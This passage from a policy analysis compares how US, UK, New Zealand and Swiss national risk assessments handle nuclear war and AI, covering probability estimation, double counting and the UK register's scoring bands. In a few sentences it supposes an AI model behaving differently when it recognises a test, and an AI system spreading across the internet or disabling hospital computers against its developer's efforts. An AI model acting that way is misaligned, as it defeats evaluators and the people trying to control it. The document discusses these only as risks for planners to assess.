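On the other side, *a case for nuanced risk assessment* defends assigning probabilities to events that have no clear precedent. Two officials may both call a risk "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other 20%, and using numbers exposes the difference. Numbers also let people track how opinion changes as evidence arrives, and hold forecasters accountable. Accountability is the weakest of these arguments, because nobody would be left to score a forecast after extinction, though forecasts of AI progress can be checked in the meantime. Another argument is that officials who refuse to estimate probabilities still have to divide a budget between threats, and how they divide it implies a view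 of the odds.

Lohn offers a compromise that keeps numbers but separates randomness from ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

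Lohn applies this to the concerned group's 25% for AI by splitting an expert's confidence into three parts that add up to 100%.

| | Confident of catastrophe | Confident of no catastrophe | Ignorant | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Mostly ignorant expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both experts would answer 25% if asked for a probability. A minister should react to them differently, because the second is reporting that almost nothing is known, which makes research more valuable. A drawback of the method is that it can't rank a risk with 0.1% belief and 99.7% plausibility above or below most others.

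AI presents a further difficulty because analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that they invent plausible catastrophes in a structured way, then estimate the probability and losses of each. This produces usable numbers for those scenarios, but the total still excludes any that the analysts didn't think of.

RAND's team had good reason not to rank the threats by probability. But they included other people's estimates for nuclear war and AI, and could have used them to give a rough range for the cumulative risk that the Act asks about.

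### Combining unlike risks in one measure

DHS had faced a similar problem long before the Act. Congress asked for an outside review of how the department analysed risk, including whether it could analyse terrorism and natural disasters together. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) distinguishes two ways to do this. An integrated analysis converts every risk to a common measure, such as expected losses in dollars, and combines them. A comparative analysis sets the risks side by side but describes each in its own terms. The reviewers advised DHS against an integrated analysis and recommended a comparative one.

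Their objection was partly mathematical. DHS treated risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and analysts often simply multiply the three:

risk = T × V × C

For a flood, T is the probability of high water, V the probability that the levee fails, and C the damage. In a hypothetical case with a 1% annual chance of high water, a 20% chance of levee failure and $500 million of damage, the expected loss is $1 million a year. A stronger levee with a 10% chance of failure would halve that loss without changing the chance of high water. Terrorists, however, may respond to stronger defenses by choosing another target or weapon, so reducing V can change T. The National Research Council therefore judged multiplying T, V and C inadequate for terrorism and suggested game theory and other methods that allow for an adversary who adapts.

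The reviewers did not apply this reasoning to nuclear war or AI, but it also applies to them. A country that builds missile defences becomes less vulnerable, but its rival may respond by building more missiles or planning to fire sooner. People who want to misuse AI can look for ways around safeguards. The AI model itself may also respond to a safeguard, by behaving differently when it recognises a test.

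The quality of the data also differed. DHS's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were near the state of the art, and analysts had checked them against real events, though even mature risk assessments can be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. The reviewers found none of DHS's other methods adequate for supporting decisions. Combining all the estimates into one total would obscure how weak some of them were. DHS still continued to study different hazards together. Its *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011) covered natural, accidental and deliberate events, though it grouped them in separate categories.

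A common measure also requires a moral judgement about how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that people survive. The superforecasters gave a 0.074% chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100, and Lohn cites a median superforecaster estimate of 0.38% for extinction through AI. On those numbers, AI is about five times as likely to end humanity. A utilitarian who counts the trillions of people who might live in future could put AI first for that reason alone. Others give more weight to obligations to people alive now, and might put a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe first. Willis and colleagues discuss both views and choose a framework that does not depend on either.

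The 2010 reviewers were more hopeful about comparing actions, such as investments in resilience, because one model can estimate how much each action would reduce losses from several hazards. Baum and Barrett noted that the relative size of the hazards matters less when comparing actions this way.

Officials would also have trouble finding a nuclear estimate for any combined assessment. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found that US agencies analyse many specific nuclear questions, but few had tried to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. Leaders relied heavily on their own judgement, informed by intelligence. The intelligence agencies study what adversaries might do, but for longstanding oversight reasons they do not study how adversaries would interact with US plans. Since each side in a nuclear crisis reacts to the other, their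 analysis leaves out a large part of the risk.

Other officials planned around a worst-case or most-likely scenario, which can hide rare routes to disaster. The National Academies recommended examining many scenarios and how they connect. Some of the decision-makers they consulted wanted analysis from outside the Defense Department to cover more pathways and outcomes. An all-hazards office could in principle host this work if it had access to the necessary classified information.

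### How AI changes nuclear risk

The best reason to study these risks together is that they affect each other. A pandemic could raise the risk of war between nuclear powers, and a war could leave countries unable to cooperate against an approaching asteroid. Willis and colleagues also identify causes common to all six threats, including technological change and weak international governance.

AI has more of these connections than most threats do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* criticizes policy experts for usually examining dangerous technologies in isolation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that AI risk comes from how capable tools interact with the institutions and infrastructure around them. It uses the same three factors as DHS and suggests that AI may raise all of them at once by letting attackers do more, giving complex systems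 more weak points, and leaving people less time to limit the damage. If AI raised each factor by a fifth, their product would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). The 2010 review's warning about multiplication also applies here, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

The report draws on workshops with over 300 people, so it is more a way of thinking about the risk than a measurement of it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, funded the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) makes a simpler version of the argument, that AI changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks.

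In RAND's nuclear example, a military system that uses AI to interpret warning data wrongly reports an incoming attack, because of a design flaw or enemy deception, and a leader orders retaliation. Willis and colleagues consider this kind of mistake much more likely than a launch by a machine alone. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* agrees that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines, but argues that AI makes people more likely to start a war through arms racing and miscalculation.

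Separate assessments of nuclear war and AI could easily miscount a nuclear war started by AI. Suppose there are 1,000 possible versions of the next 30 years. In 100 of them, a nuclear war starts for reasons unconnected with AI. In another 20, a false warning from an AI system starts one. In 30 more, AI causes a catastrophe without nuclear weapons. That makes 150 catastrophic futures, but if two teams of analysts assess the risks separately, their totals depend on how they divide the work.

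| Who counts the 20 wars that AI starts | Nuclear team | AI team | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Both teams | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| Nuclear team only | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| AI team only | 100 | 50 | 150 |

Neither team counts the wars if the nuclear analysts assume that warning systems will work as they always have and the AI analysts leave all nuclear deaths to their colleagues. The wars are counted twice if each team includes every catastrophe that involves its subject. Even when the total is right, the comparison depends on which team counts the wars. Nuclear war looks four times as likely as an AI catastrophe in the third row, but only twice as likely in the fourth. A joint assessment can solve this by recording each event once and listing all its causes. Officials could then also see that a second, independent check on warnings could prevent all 20 wars, whichever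 team's budget pays for it.

RAND's study avoids double counting because it never adds the risks up, but it covers the interaction between AI and nuclear risk unevenly. The AI chapter discusses nuclear war at some length, while the nuclear chapter mentions AI briefly. The table explaining why nuclear risk is rising cites only proliferation and growing conflict between nuclear powers.

### Thirty years or one

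Whether nuclear war or AI ranks as the greater risk can also depend on how far ahead the assessors look. The Act covers 30 years, while the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment deals mainly with the next year. Converting an estimate from one period to the other is simple if the risk has a constant annual rate.

| Event | In one year | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of a 3 km asteroid | 0.00001% | 0.0003% |
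| Supereruption | 0.007% | 0.2% |
| Large-scale nuclear war, at Hellman's 1% a year | 1% | 26% |

The risk from AI has no constant rate, so a one-year estimate can't simply be scaled up to 30 years. A one-year assessment covers models that exist or are close to release, many of which analysts can test, while a 30-year assessment also includes systems that nobody has designed yet. An intelligence officer could therefore rank AI below nuclear war for next year while a DHS planner ranked it above nuclear war for the next three decades, and they might not disagree. The shorter assessment is more useful for spotting an imminent crisis, and the longer one for deciding whether to start work that takes decades, such as rebuilding arms control or making food supplies more resilient.

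Willis and colleagues made five recommendations for managing risks whose evidence and timing differ so much:

- use assessments that cover many types of consequence, and manage the threats with a varied set of actions;
- coordinate and expand federal research on the risks and how to reduce them;
- write plans for a threat when adequate evidence supports the assessment;
- expand international cooperation;
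- where uncertainty will remain, test strategies against many scenarios, with exercises that involve policymakers.

The advice to plan where evidence is adequate favours threats that agencies already know how to handle, such as small asteroids, regional eruptions and extreme weather. The team thought evacuation and civil defence for these events would also help after a limited nuclear attack. For AI, they relied mainly on research and scenario testing, and considered the uncertainty too great to identify response and recovery measures. A government that followed the recommendations literally could plan in most detail for the threats it understands best, which may not be the ones most likely to set back civilisation.

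## Where do nuclear war and AI appear in the UK's National Risk Register?

The UK's National Risk Register publishes one score for nuclear war, for a limited exchange between two other countries, and none for AI. Officials also have a scenario for a nuclear attack on Britain but do not publish a score for it. They treat AI mainly as a long-term pressure that makes other emergencies worse. They score nearly every emergency on the list for likelihood and impact, whereas RAND's analysts declined to put probabilities at the centre of their comparison.

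| Danger | Where officials deal with it | Score in the public register |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war between two other states | Risk 65 in the 2026 edition | Significant impact, 1–5% likelihood |
| Nuclear attack on the UK | A separate scenario | None |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism | Risks 7, 8 and 9 | Varies with the scale of the attack |
| Accident at a UK nuclear power station | Its own entry | Catastrophic impact |
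| Cyberattack that uses AI | The entries on cyberattacks | Only for the attack as a whole |
| Gradual harm from AI | The Chronic Risks Analysis | None |
| Loss of control of an AI system | A science department's AI risk register | None |

### From the classified assessment to the public list

Officials draw the register from the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document for central government and local emergency planners. They begin by asking experts in departments, the devolved governments, universities and industry which emergencies to include. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), they want a representative set of risks rather than a complete one, so that planners can work out the consequences that many emergencies share.

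Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which estimates its likelihood and impact. The owner works with experts to describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The 2026 scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill.

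The owner of a non-malicious risk, such as an accident or a storm, uses data, models and expert judgement to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism, the period is two years, because these threats can change much faster. Analysts assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine all three into one percentage.

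Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and reduce the seven scores to one. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes this step as combining the scores, while the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the result as driven by the most severe consequences. Neither description specifies a formula, and the choice of formula can change the rating. For example, a disaster that scores 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 would be "moderate" based on its average of 3 but "catastrophic" based on its highest score.

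Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the owner's work, looking for uncertainties and inconsistent scores. The most cross-cutting risks go to independent review groups. An internal method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists ten of these groups, including one for cyber risks and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The list, which may not be complete, has no group for AI.

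Officials then plot each risk on a matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. They also rate their confidence in each score, and individual entries show the uncertainty as lines extending from a dot.

The government leaves the most sensitive risks out of the published register and groups some others, plotting each group at the average of its members' scores. If three attack scenarios scored 5, 3 and 1 for impact, the group would appear at 3, and readers could not tell that one was catastrophic. In the 2025 register, all conventional attacks on infrastructure shared one averaged position.

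The public list can also lag behind the classified one. A document published by the UK Parliament describes a cyberattack on the police as a new risk in the classified assessment, "not yet in the public version". The Cabinet Office added that risk to the public register in July 2026. Officials can now update the assessment whenever the evidence changes, and the January 2025 register was the first to follow this system.

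### The bands

Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. They assess impact using indicators such as deaths and economic cost.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
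| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions |

The thresholds for deaths rise about fivefold from one band to the next, while those for cost rise tenfold. The implied amount of money equivalent to one death therefore rises with severity, from a little over £1 million at the threshold between minor and limited (about eight deaths or £10 million) to £10 million at the threshold between significant and catastrophic (about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion).

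Assessing malicious risks over two years and accidents over five also makes malicious risks look less likely by comparison. An accident with a 20% chance over five years and an attack with a 20% chance over two would both score 4. If the attack's annual probability stayed the same, its chance over five years would be 43%, which would score 5. Officials have a good reason to look only two years ahead at an attacker's plans, but plotting both kinds of risk on one matrix hides the difference in time windows.

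### The July 2026 edition

The current register, published on 14 July 2026, covers 95 risks, six more than the 2025 edition. Of these, 87 stand alone and eight are linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) counts seven additions and one removal, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. Its press release and the guide together name eight new risks, so officials may have counted two of them as one:

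- a cyberattack on data infrastructure;
- other disruption to data infrastructure;
- a cyberattack on water infrastructure;
- a cyberattack on police systems;
- "digital resilience failure", a widespread IT breakdown like the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024;
- interference in the democratic process;
- severe disruption to the criminal justice system;
- accidental damage to the national gas network.

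Five of the eight are digital. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that all three new cyberattacks have a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which allows for up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds in losses. Their scores may be identical because the register groups cyberattacks on infrastructure and plots the average. A water company could need several months to recover from such an attack. The uncertainty range for digital resilience failure runs from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact.

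Officials also raised the impact rating of a water supply failure to catastrophic, after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than they had expected. They kept an unknown disease, or "disease X", among the most significant risks.

### AI as a chronic risk

The government separates acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which cause harm gradually over years. It classes AI as chronic. The register last included chronic risks in 2020. The government then set up a separate process for them because it found estimates of probability and impact less useful for systemic, long-lasting problems. In that process, analysts study possible futures and how the parts of a system affect each other.

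The 2025 register listed 26 drivers of chronic risk under seven themes. The technology and cybersecurity theme included the "use and capability" of AI, along with end-to-end encryption and the dominance of a few global technology companies. The register's examples of AI's possible effects included more misinformation and, if AI is handled badly, a less competitive economy. Both are much less severe than the global catastrophes that Congress asked DHS to assess.

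At that point the analysis behind the list was classified. The government has since published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which it describes as a practical tool for businesses, universities and civil society as well as for government. Whenever officials update the register, each risk owner must show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with the owner's acute risk and make it worse.

The UK Government warns that AI can automate cyberattacks, making them faster and letting less skilled people carry them out. Pashby (2026), in *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, reports that the 2026 register also applies this warning to civil nuclear power stations. The published nuclear war scenario involves a state that misreads a rival's intentions, but it does not consider whether AI in a warning system might cause the mistake.

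The public list appears to include no acute AI scenario. AI is not in any of the titles in the 2025 register, and none of the risks added in 2026 is a failure or loss of control of an AI system. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss of control. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not promise that it would, but replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no likelihood or impact for them.

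The chronic label suits some of AI's effects, such as a slow loss of jobs or of trust in what people read, but it suits loss of control over an AI system less well. If a system disabled hospital computers or spread across the internet while its developer tried to stop it, that would be a discrete event needing an emergency response within hours, which fits the government's definition of an acute risk.

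The classification matters in practice because each acute risk in the register comes with a worst-case scenario, a score and a list of the capabilities needed to respond. Local planners and businesses get none of these for loss of control, though they can use the entries on power cuts, cyberattacks and digital failure, which would cover many of the same consequences. Loss of control might also be hard to score with the register's methods. The method for attacks starts from the intent of a malicious person or state, and an AI system acting against its developer's wishes might have neither behind it. The method for accidents starts from data and models, and there is little of either for an event that has never happened.

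The present arrangement has some merit. A science department that follows AI closely can revise its scenarios without fitting them into a matrix designed for floods and fires, and rating loss of control as 1–5% likely would imply more knowledge than anyone has. The register could still include the scenario without a score, as it does with a conventional attack on Britain.

### A nuclear war in the same cell as a heatwave

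The public entry, the Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, comes from the 2023 edition. It describes a state that wrongly believes an attack is imminent and launches a nuclear strike. In the reasonable worst case, a limited war between two states causes catastrophic casualties in the region. Fallout and changes in the climate damage food production and cause famine, and the price of basic foods in the UK rises dramatically. Many people may migrate to the UK. The UK's response would include radiation monitoring, humanitarian aid and extra work at the border. The entry's list of capabilities needed does not mention food supplies, although such lists are not exhaustive.

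In the 2026 guide's matrix, this risk shares a cell with heatwaves, a failure of the gas supply, conventional attacks on infrastructure, and coastal, river and surface-water flooding. The cell appears to represent significant impact and a likelihood of 1–5%.

The match with heatwaves and floods is new. In the 2025 register, nuclear miscalculation had the same impact score as those risks but was one likelihood band higher, at 5–25%, along with severe space weather, extreme cold and an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease. AlterNet reported the same 5–25% for the 2023 edition. The guide's account of recent changes does not explain the drop in likelihood, which could be large or trivial because a move from 24% to 2% would look the same on the matrix as one from 5.1% to 4.9%.

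It is also unclear whether officials count a mistaken launch as malicious, and so which window applies. The answer changes the annual probability considerably.

| Published likelihood | Per year, if the window is two years | Per year, if the window is five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5–25% (2025) | 2.5–13.4% | 1.0–5.6% |
| 1–5% (2026) | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1.0% |

Even the lowest of these figures, 0.2% a year, amounts to about 6% over 30 years, the period in the American Act. But the British figures are for a limited war between two other states, so they can't be compared directly with Martin Hellman's estimate of 1% a year for a large-scale nuclear war.

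Nuclear war shares an impact score with flooding mainly because officials focus on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. If a war killed 20 million people overseas and 300 in Britain, it would score 4 for British deaths, the same as a flood that killed 300 people in Britain. This makes some sense for a national register, because British planners have to deal with the consequences at home. But it also makes the register a poor guide to global catastrophic risk, which by definition falls mostly on people elsewhere.

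Even if only domestic effects count, a score of 4 may be low. Britain has about 28 million households. If each paid £10 a week more for food for a year, the total would be about £15 billion, enough to reach the top band for economic cost. Officials may not count higher food prices as an economic cost, or lower scores on other dimensions may have reduced the overall score.

An accident at a nuclear power station has a higher impact score than this nuclear war scenario. In *Civil nuclear accident*, the Cabinet Office expects no immediate deaths from radiation outside the site, yet the 2025 matrix puts such an accident in the catastrophic band. This is partly because the accident would happen in Britain. British law also requires planning for nuclear accidents far beyond a reasonable worst case, so this scenario is more extreme, relative to what is likely, than most others.

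### How very different disasters get the same score

The top band for deaths has no upper limit. This doesn't affect risk 65, which is below that band, but it does affect disasters that could kill large numbers of people in the UK. The register's bands for deaths rise by a factor of five, so continuing them beyond 1,000 would divide the top band at 5,000, 25,000 and so on.

| Deaths | Score now | Score if the bands continued |
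|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 5 | 5 |
| 345,000 | 5 | 8 |
| 69 million, roughly the UK population | 5 | 11 |
| 8.2 billion, roughly everyone alive | 5 | 14 |

The second row is a pandemic in which half the UK's population falls ill and 1% of those people die, a fatality rate chosen only for illustration. In 2026 the pandemic has the same impact and likelihood scores as a failure of the water supply. The matrix cannot show whether one is a hundred times worse than the other. It also could not distinguish a single nuclear explosion in a British city from an all-out attack on the country.

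Short assessment windows also hide differences in likelihood, because the bottom band has no lower limit. Almost every very rare event scores 1 over five years, but some would score higher over a century.

| Event | Chance in 5 years | Score | Chance in 100 years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical disaster, once in 3,000 years | 0.17% | 1 | 3.3% | 3 |
| Supereruption, once in 15,000 years | 0.03% | 1 | 0.7% | 2 |
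| Impact of a 3 km asteroid, once in 10 million years | 0.00005% | 1 | 0.001% | 1 |

On the five-year matrix, a supereruption and the asteroid look equally unlikely, although the eruption is more than 600 times as frequent.

A short window also misses later growth in a risk, which is a bigger problem for AI. For example, two hypothetical risks could each have a probability of 0.3% a year for the next five years. Both would have a 1.5% chance of happening in that period and score 3. If the first then stayed at 0.3% a year while the second rose to 3%, their chances of happening over 30 years would be 9% and 54%. A planner who updates the matrix regularly would eventually see the second risk rise, but perhaps too late to start work that takes decades.

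Leaving out extreme outcomes can also give very different risks the same score. Suppose two more invented disasters each have a 3% chance of killing 500 people, but the second also has a 0.1% chance of killing ten million. If officials exclude that outcome as too unlikely, both disasters score 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Multiplying each number of deaths by its probability gives an expected 15 deaths for the first disaster and 10,015 for the second, of which 10,000 come from the excluded outcome.

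The published scenario for nuclear miscalculation stops at a limited war between two states, but such a war might draw in their allies. Willis and colleagues linked the extreme versions with hundreds of millions of direct deaths. Officials could score several versions separately, as they already do when versions differ greatly in impact or need different plans. For example, they score national and regional failures of the electricity network separately. Their unpublished scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK may already cover some of the more severe versions.

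### The case for the method

The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool for professionals, not a prediction. A local emergency planner preparing for floods, fires and power cuts needs a scale that separates an accident with 20 deaths from one with 500. Stretching five bands from a single death to the whole human population would make each band span a factor of nearly 100, so a train crash that killed two people would score the same as one that killed 90. A scale with 14 bands would avoid this, but most of the upper ones would be empty.

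Reasonable worst-case scenarios have a similar justification. If every department planned for the most extreme event it could imagine, hospitals and councils would have no sensible way to decide how many beds or pumps to buy. The scenarios give them a demanding but finite target. A common method also makes departments answer the same questions and lets outsiders check the answers.

The government sometimes claims more than this. Its 2026 guide says the consistent approach lets practitioners and businesses "compare different threats accurately" and prioritise their actions. That is roughly true for floods and storms, where officials have records and most outcomes fall within the bands, but not for nuclear war. If nuclear war and another risk have equal scores, that shows only that the chosen scenarios have broadly similar consequences for Britain. A minister who used the scores to divide money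 between flood defences and preventing nuclear war would be misusing them.

Secrecy is another reason not to read too much into the register's omissions. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* describes a conventional missile attack on Britain but omits its position on the matrix, which is held at a higher classification. A note to the entry discloses that a separate nuclear scenario exists. The government is also updating its classified "War Books", crisis plans last revised in 2004. The lack of a published score for a nuclear attack is therefore no evidence that officials have ignored the danger. But outside experts cannot test the officials' assumptions about it, even though the government gives outside scrutiny as one of its reasons for publishing the register.

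### Reviews since the pandemic

COVID-19 exposed a weakness in planning around one scenario. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, and officials assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with plans for other airborne diseases. After the COVID-19 and Grenfell Tower inquiries recommended changes to how the UK Government assesses and manages risk, the government said it was reshaping its reasonable worst cases to include multiple, varied scenarios. The 2026 pandemic scenario covers an unknown pathogen, and the guide notes that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than 50%.

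The same reform would help with nuclear war. A limited regional war, a wider war that draws in Britain's allies and an attack on Britain need different preparations, but only the first has a public score. For AI, officials could write a scenario in which criminals use a model to attack hospitals, which would fit the existing method for malicious risks. They could also write one in which a model acts against its developer's instructions, to test whether the government's division between acute and chronic risks still works.

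In *Are we ready?* (November 2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee criticised the government for planning mostly for single crises, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and neglecting a "polycrisis", in which several happen together or set each other off. The committee also thought ministers should be franker with the public about threats.

A matrix of separate dots has the same limitation as the plans the committee criticised. Suppose a national power cut and a failure of the water supply each have a 3% chance over five years. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.09%, which would score 1 for likelihood. If every such power cut also stops the water pumps, the chance of both is 3%, which would score 3. The two dots would be in the same places either way. Officials consider some of these links in their scenarios, and the 2026 guide advises infrastructure operators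 to plan for simultaneous power and water outages.

AI could make such combinations more likely by helping one group attack several systems at once. The Lords committee cites the Director of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, who has said that AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyberattacks to the development of biological weapons. Each risk owner must now consider how AI affects their own risk, but a campaign against electricity, water and hospitals at once would involve several owners, and someone at the centre of government would have to combine their assessments.

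## What do other countries' assessments include and leave out?

New Zealand and Switzerland both compare a wide range of emergencies, but neither publishes a scenario for a nuclear war abroad or for an AI system that escapes human control. Such assessments have rarely covered war. European governments began writing them in the early 2000s, as they widened security policy from military defence to civil protection, according to *National Risk Assessments*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Most of the early ones covered only civil risks.

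| | Nuclear war abroad | Nuclear attack at home | AI | Time frame | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Not named | Not named | Misuse or disruption, under emerging technologies | None published | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Switzerland | No scenario | No scenario | No scenario | Expected loss per year, updated every five years | Federal Office for Civil Protection |
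| United Kingdom | A limited war, with a score | A scenario without a public score | A chronic risk | Two or five years | Cabinet Office |
| United States | Yes | Yes, as part of nuclear war | Yes | 10 and 30 years | DHS and FEMA |

### New Zealand's register

New Zealand has managed its most serious risks from the centre of government since 1987. In 2001 ministers adopted a definition of national security that covered all hazards and threats. They narrowed it to malicious threats in 2022–23 because they thought the security environment had become much more challenging. The broader arrangements continued under a new name, the National Resilience System. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) describes how the system works in its *National Resilience System Handbook* (2026), which makes DPMC the system's overall leader.

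DPMC's public register lists 28 risks, from earthquakes to organised crime. DPMC assigns each risk to at least one "strategic coordination agency". Under DPMC's *National Risk and Resilience Framework* (2026), this agency leads the government's long-term approach to the risk and reports to DPMC on whether the approach is working. A lead agency manages the response if the event happens.

New Zealand's assessment does not mention nuclear war by name. Its entry on armed conflict concentrates on wars to which New Zealand decides to commit its own forces or other national capabilities, so a nuclear war between the United States and China might fall outside it if New Zealand stayed out. The effects would still come under "major trade disruption", for which officials list armed conflict as a possible cause.

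AI shares an entry with biotechnology, quantum computing and autonomous systems. Most of the examples are of deliberate harm, such as people using AI to automate cyberattacks or spread disinformation. None involves an AI system acting against its developer's wishes, although the entry's title refers to disruption from "adoption or misuse", which is broad enough to include that.

### Boyd and Wilson's critique

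The best-known critics of this system are Matt Boyd, who runs a research company and a charity concerned with how islands could survive global catastrophes, and Nick Wilson, a public health professor at the University of Otago. In August 2025 DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment published a draft briefing on the country's long-term resilience to hazards. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) praised the draft's emphasis on acting before a crisis, but argued that it concentrated on familiar local natural hazards and left out large-scale nuclear conflict, huge volcanic eruptions overseas and engineered pandemics. It also mentioned failures of advanced AI.

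Their argument depends on New Zealand's geography. The country is far from likely targets, grows plenty of food and has abundant renewable energy, so it might survive a northern hemisphere nuclear war better than most. But it imports fuel, fertiliser, machinery and spare parts. In earlier research, Boyd and Wilson concluded that the main dangers from such a war would be a long breakdown in trade, which could leave farm machinery without fuel, and a nuclear winter that reduced harvests. Several other catastrophes would also harm New Zealand by cutting off imports.

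The final version, DPMC and Ministry for the Environment's *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025), came out in the same month as the critique and addresses part of it. It discusses eruptions as large as the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia, which caused famine in many parts of the world. Eruptions of that size happen once or twice in a thousand years, which implies a 3–6% chance over 30 years. They are much smaller than the supereruptions in RAND's assessment for the US government, but far more frequent.

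The briefing still leaves out war and AI. The officials say it covers hazards, whereas armed conflict and disruption from AI are national security threats, which fell under a separate briefing in 2023. They also describe such briefings as material for public discussion, not government policy, so leaving out a risk does not mean the government has decided not to prepare for it.

In *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, Boyd and Wilson (2026) gave officials credit for the changes. They accepted the administrative reason for leaving out threats, but found that the 2023 briefing discussed external crises only in broad, conceptual terms. The only mention of liquid fuel supplies in either briefing was a phrase in the annex to the second. They also called the published register little more than a list, because it has no likelihoods, worked scenarios or current plans.

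Their most important objection is that officials did not have some catastrophes in mind when they divided risks into hazards, which are non-malicious, and threats, which are malicious. A nuclear war between two distant countries is malicious, but not towards New Zealand, and an AI accident is neither malicious nor natural. Either could fit one of the categories with a little flexibility.

The government's emergency plans partly address this gap. PreventionWeb's *Catastrophic event handbook* describes a guide from the National Emergency Management Agency that divides the response to the most severe disasters into 11 workstreams, whatever the cause. Officials can add plans for particular hazards, as they have for space weather. The guide could therefore help after a catastrophe that the register does not name, but planners who have never considered a nuclear winter may not realise that the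 emergency could last for years.

Boyd and Wilson overstate how far other countries are ahead of New Zealand. They wrote in 2025 that taking these risks seriously had become "standard practice among comparable nations", and cited Britain's register and the American Act. But the only nuclear war Britain scores publicly is a limited one between two other states, and the American Act sets no firm deadline for the planning it requires. New Zealand publishes less detail than Britain, but it is not unusual in leaving out the worst cases.

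### How assumptions change the ranking

A country that added these risks to its list would still have to decide how to compare them. Boyd and Wilson's 2023 paper, *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, criticizes national risk assessments because officials seldom justify their basic assumptions and omit almost all the largest risks.

To demonstrate the first fault, the paper compares six invented risks while varying four assumptions:

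- whether to assess a challenging scenario or the worst case;
- whether to look one year ahead or 50;
- whether to discount future harm by 3% a year or not at all;
- which rule to use for turning the results into a ranking.

In an online summary written with Wilson, Boyd reports that the order of priority changed in seven of eight analyses. A simpler example shows why. Suppose one risk kills 20 people every year, while another kills nobody for 25 years and then kills 50 people a year. The first is worse over one year, but the second is worse over 50 years, with 1,250 deaths against 1,000. If officials discount future deaths by 3% a year, the first is worse over 50 years, by about 515 to 416. Each answer follows from its assumptions, but a reader who sees only the final ranking cannot tell which assumptions produced it.

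On the second fault, Boyd and Wilson argue that several existential risks have higher expected harm than all the usual entries in a national assessment, even over one year and counting only people alive today. As a rough check, the table compares New Zealand's official figures for a severe pandemic and a large tsunami with the extinction forecasts that RAND and Lohn cited. It spreads those forecasts evenly over the years to 2100 and applies them to a population of 5.3 million.

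| Event | Estimate | Expected deaths a year in New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic, without mitigation | 375,000–450,000 deaths, once in 200 years | 1,875–2,250 |
| Extinction through nuclear war, according to nuclear experts | 0.55% by 2100 | About 380 |
| Extinction through AI, according to superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | About 260 |
| Large tsunami | 33,000 deaths, once in 500 years | 66 |
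| Extinction through nuclear war, according to superforecasters | 0.074% by 2100 | About 50 |

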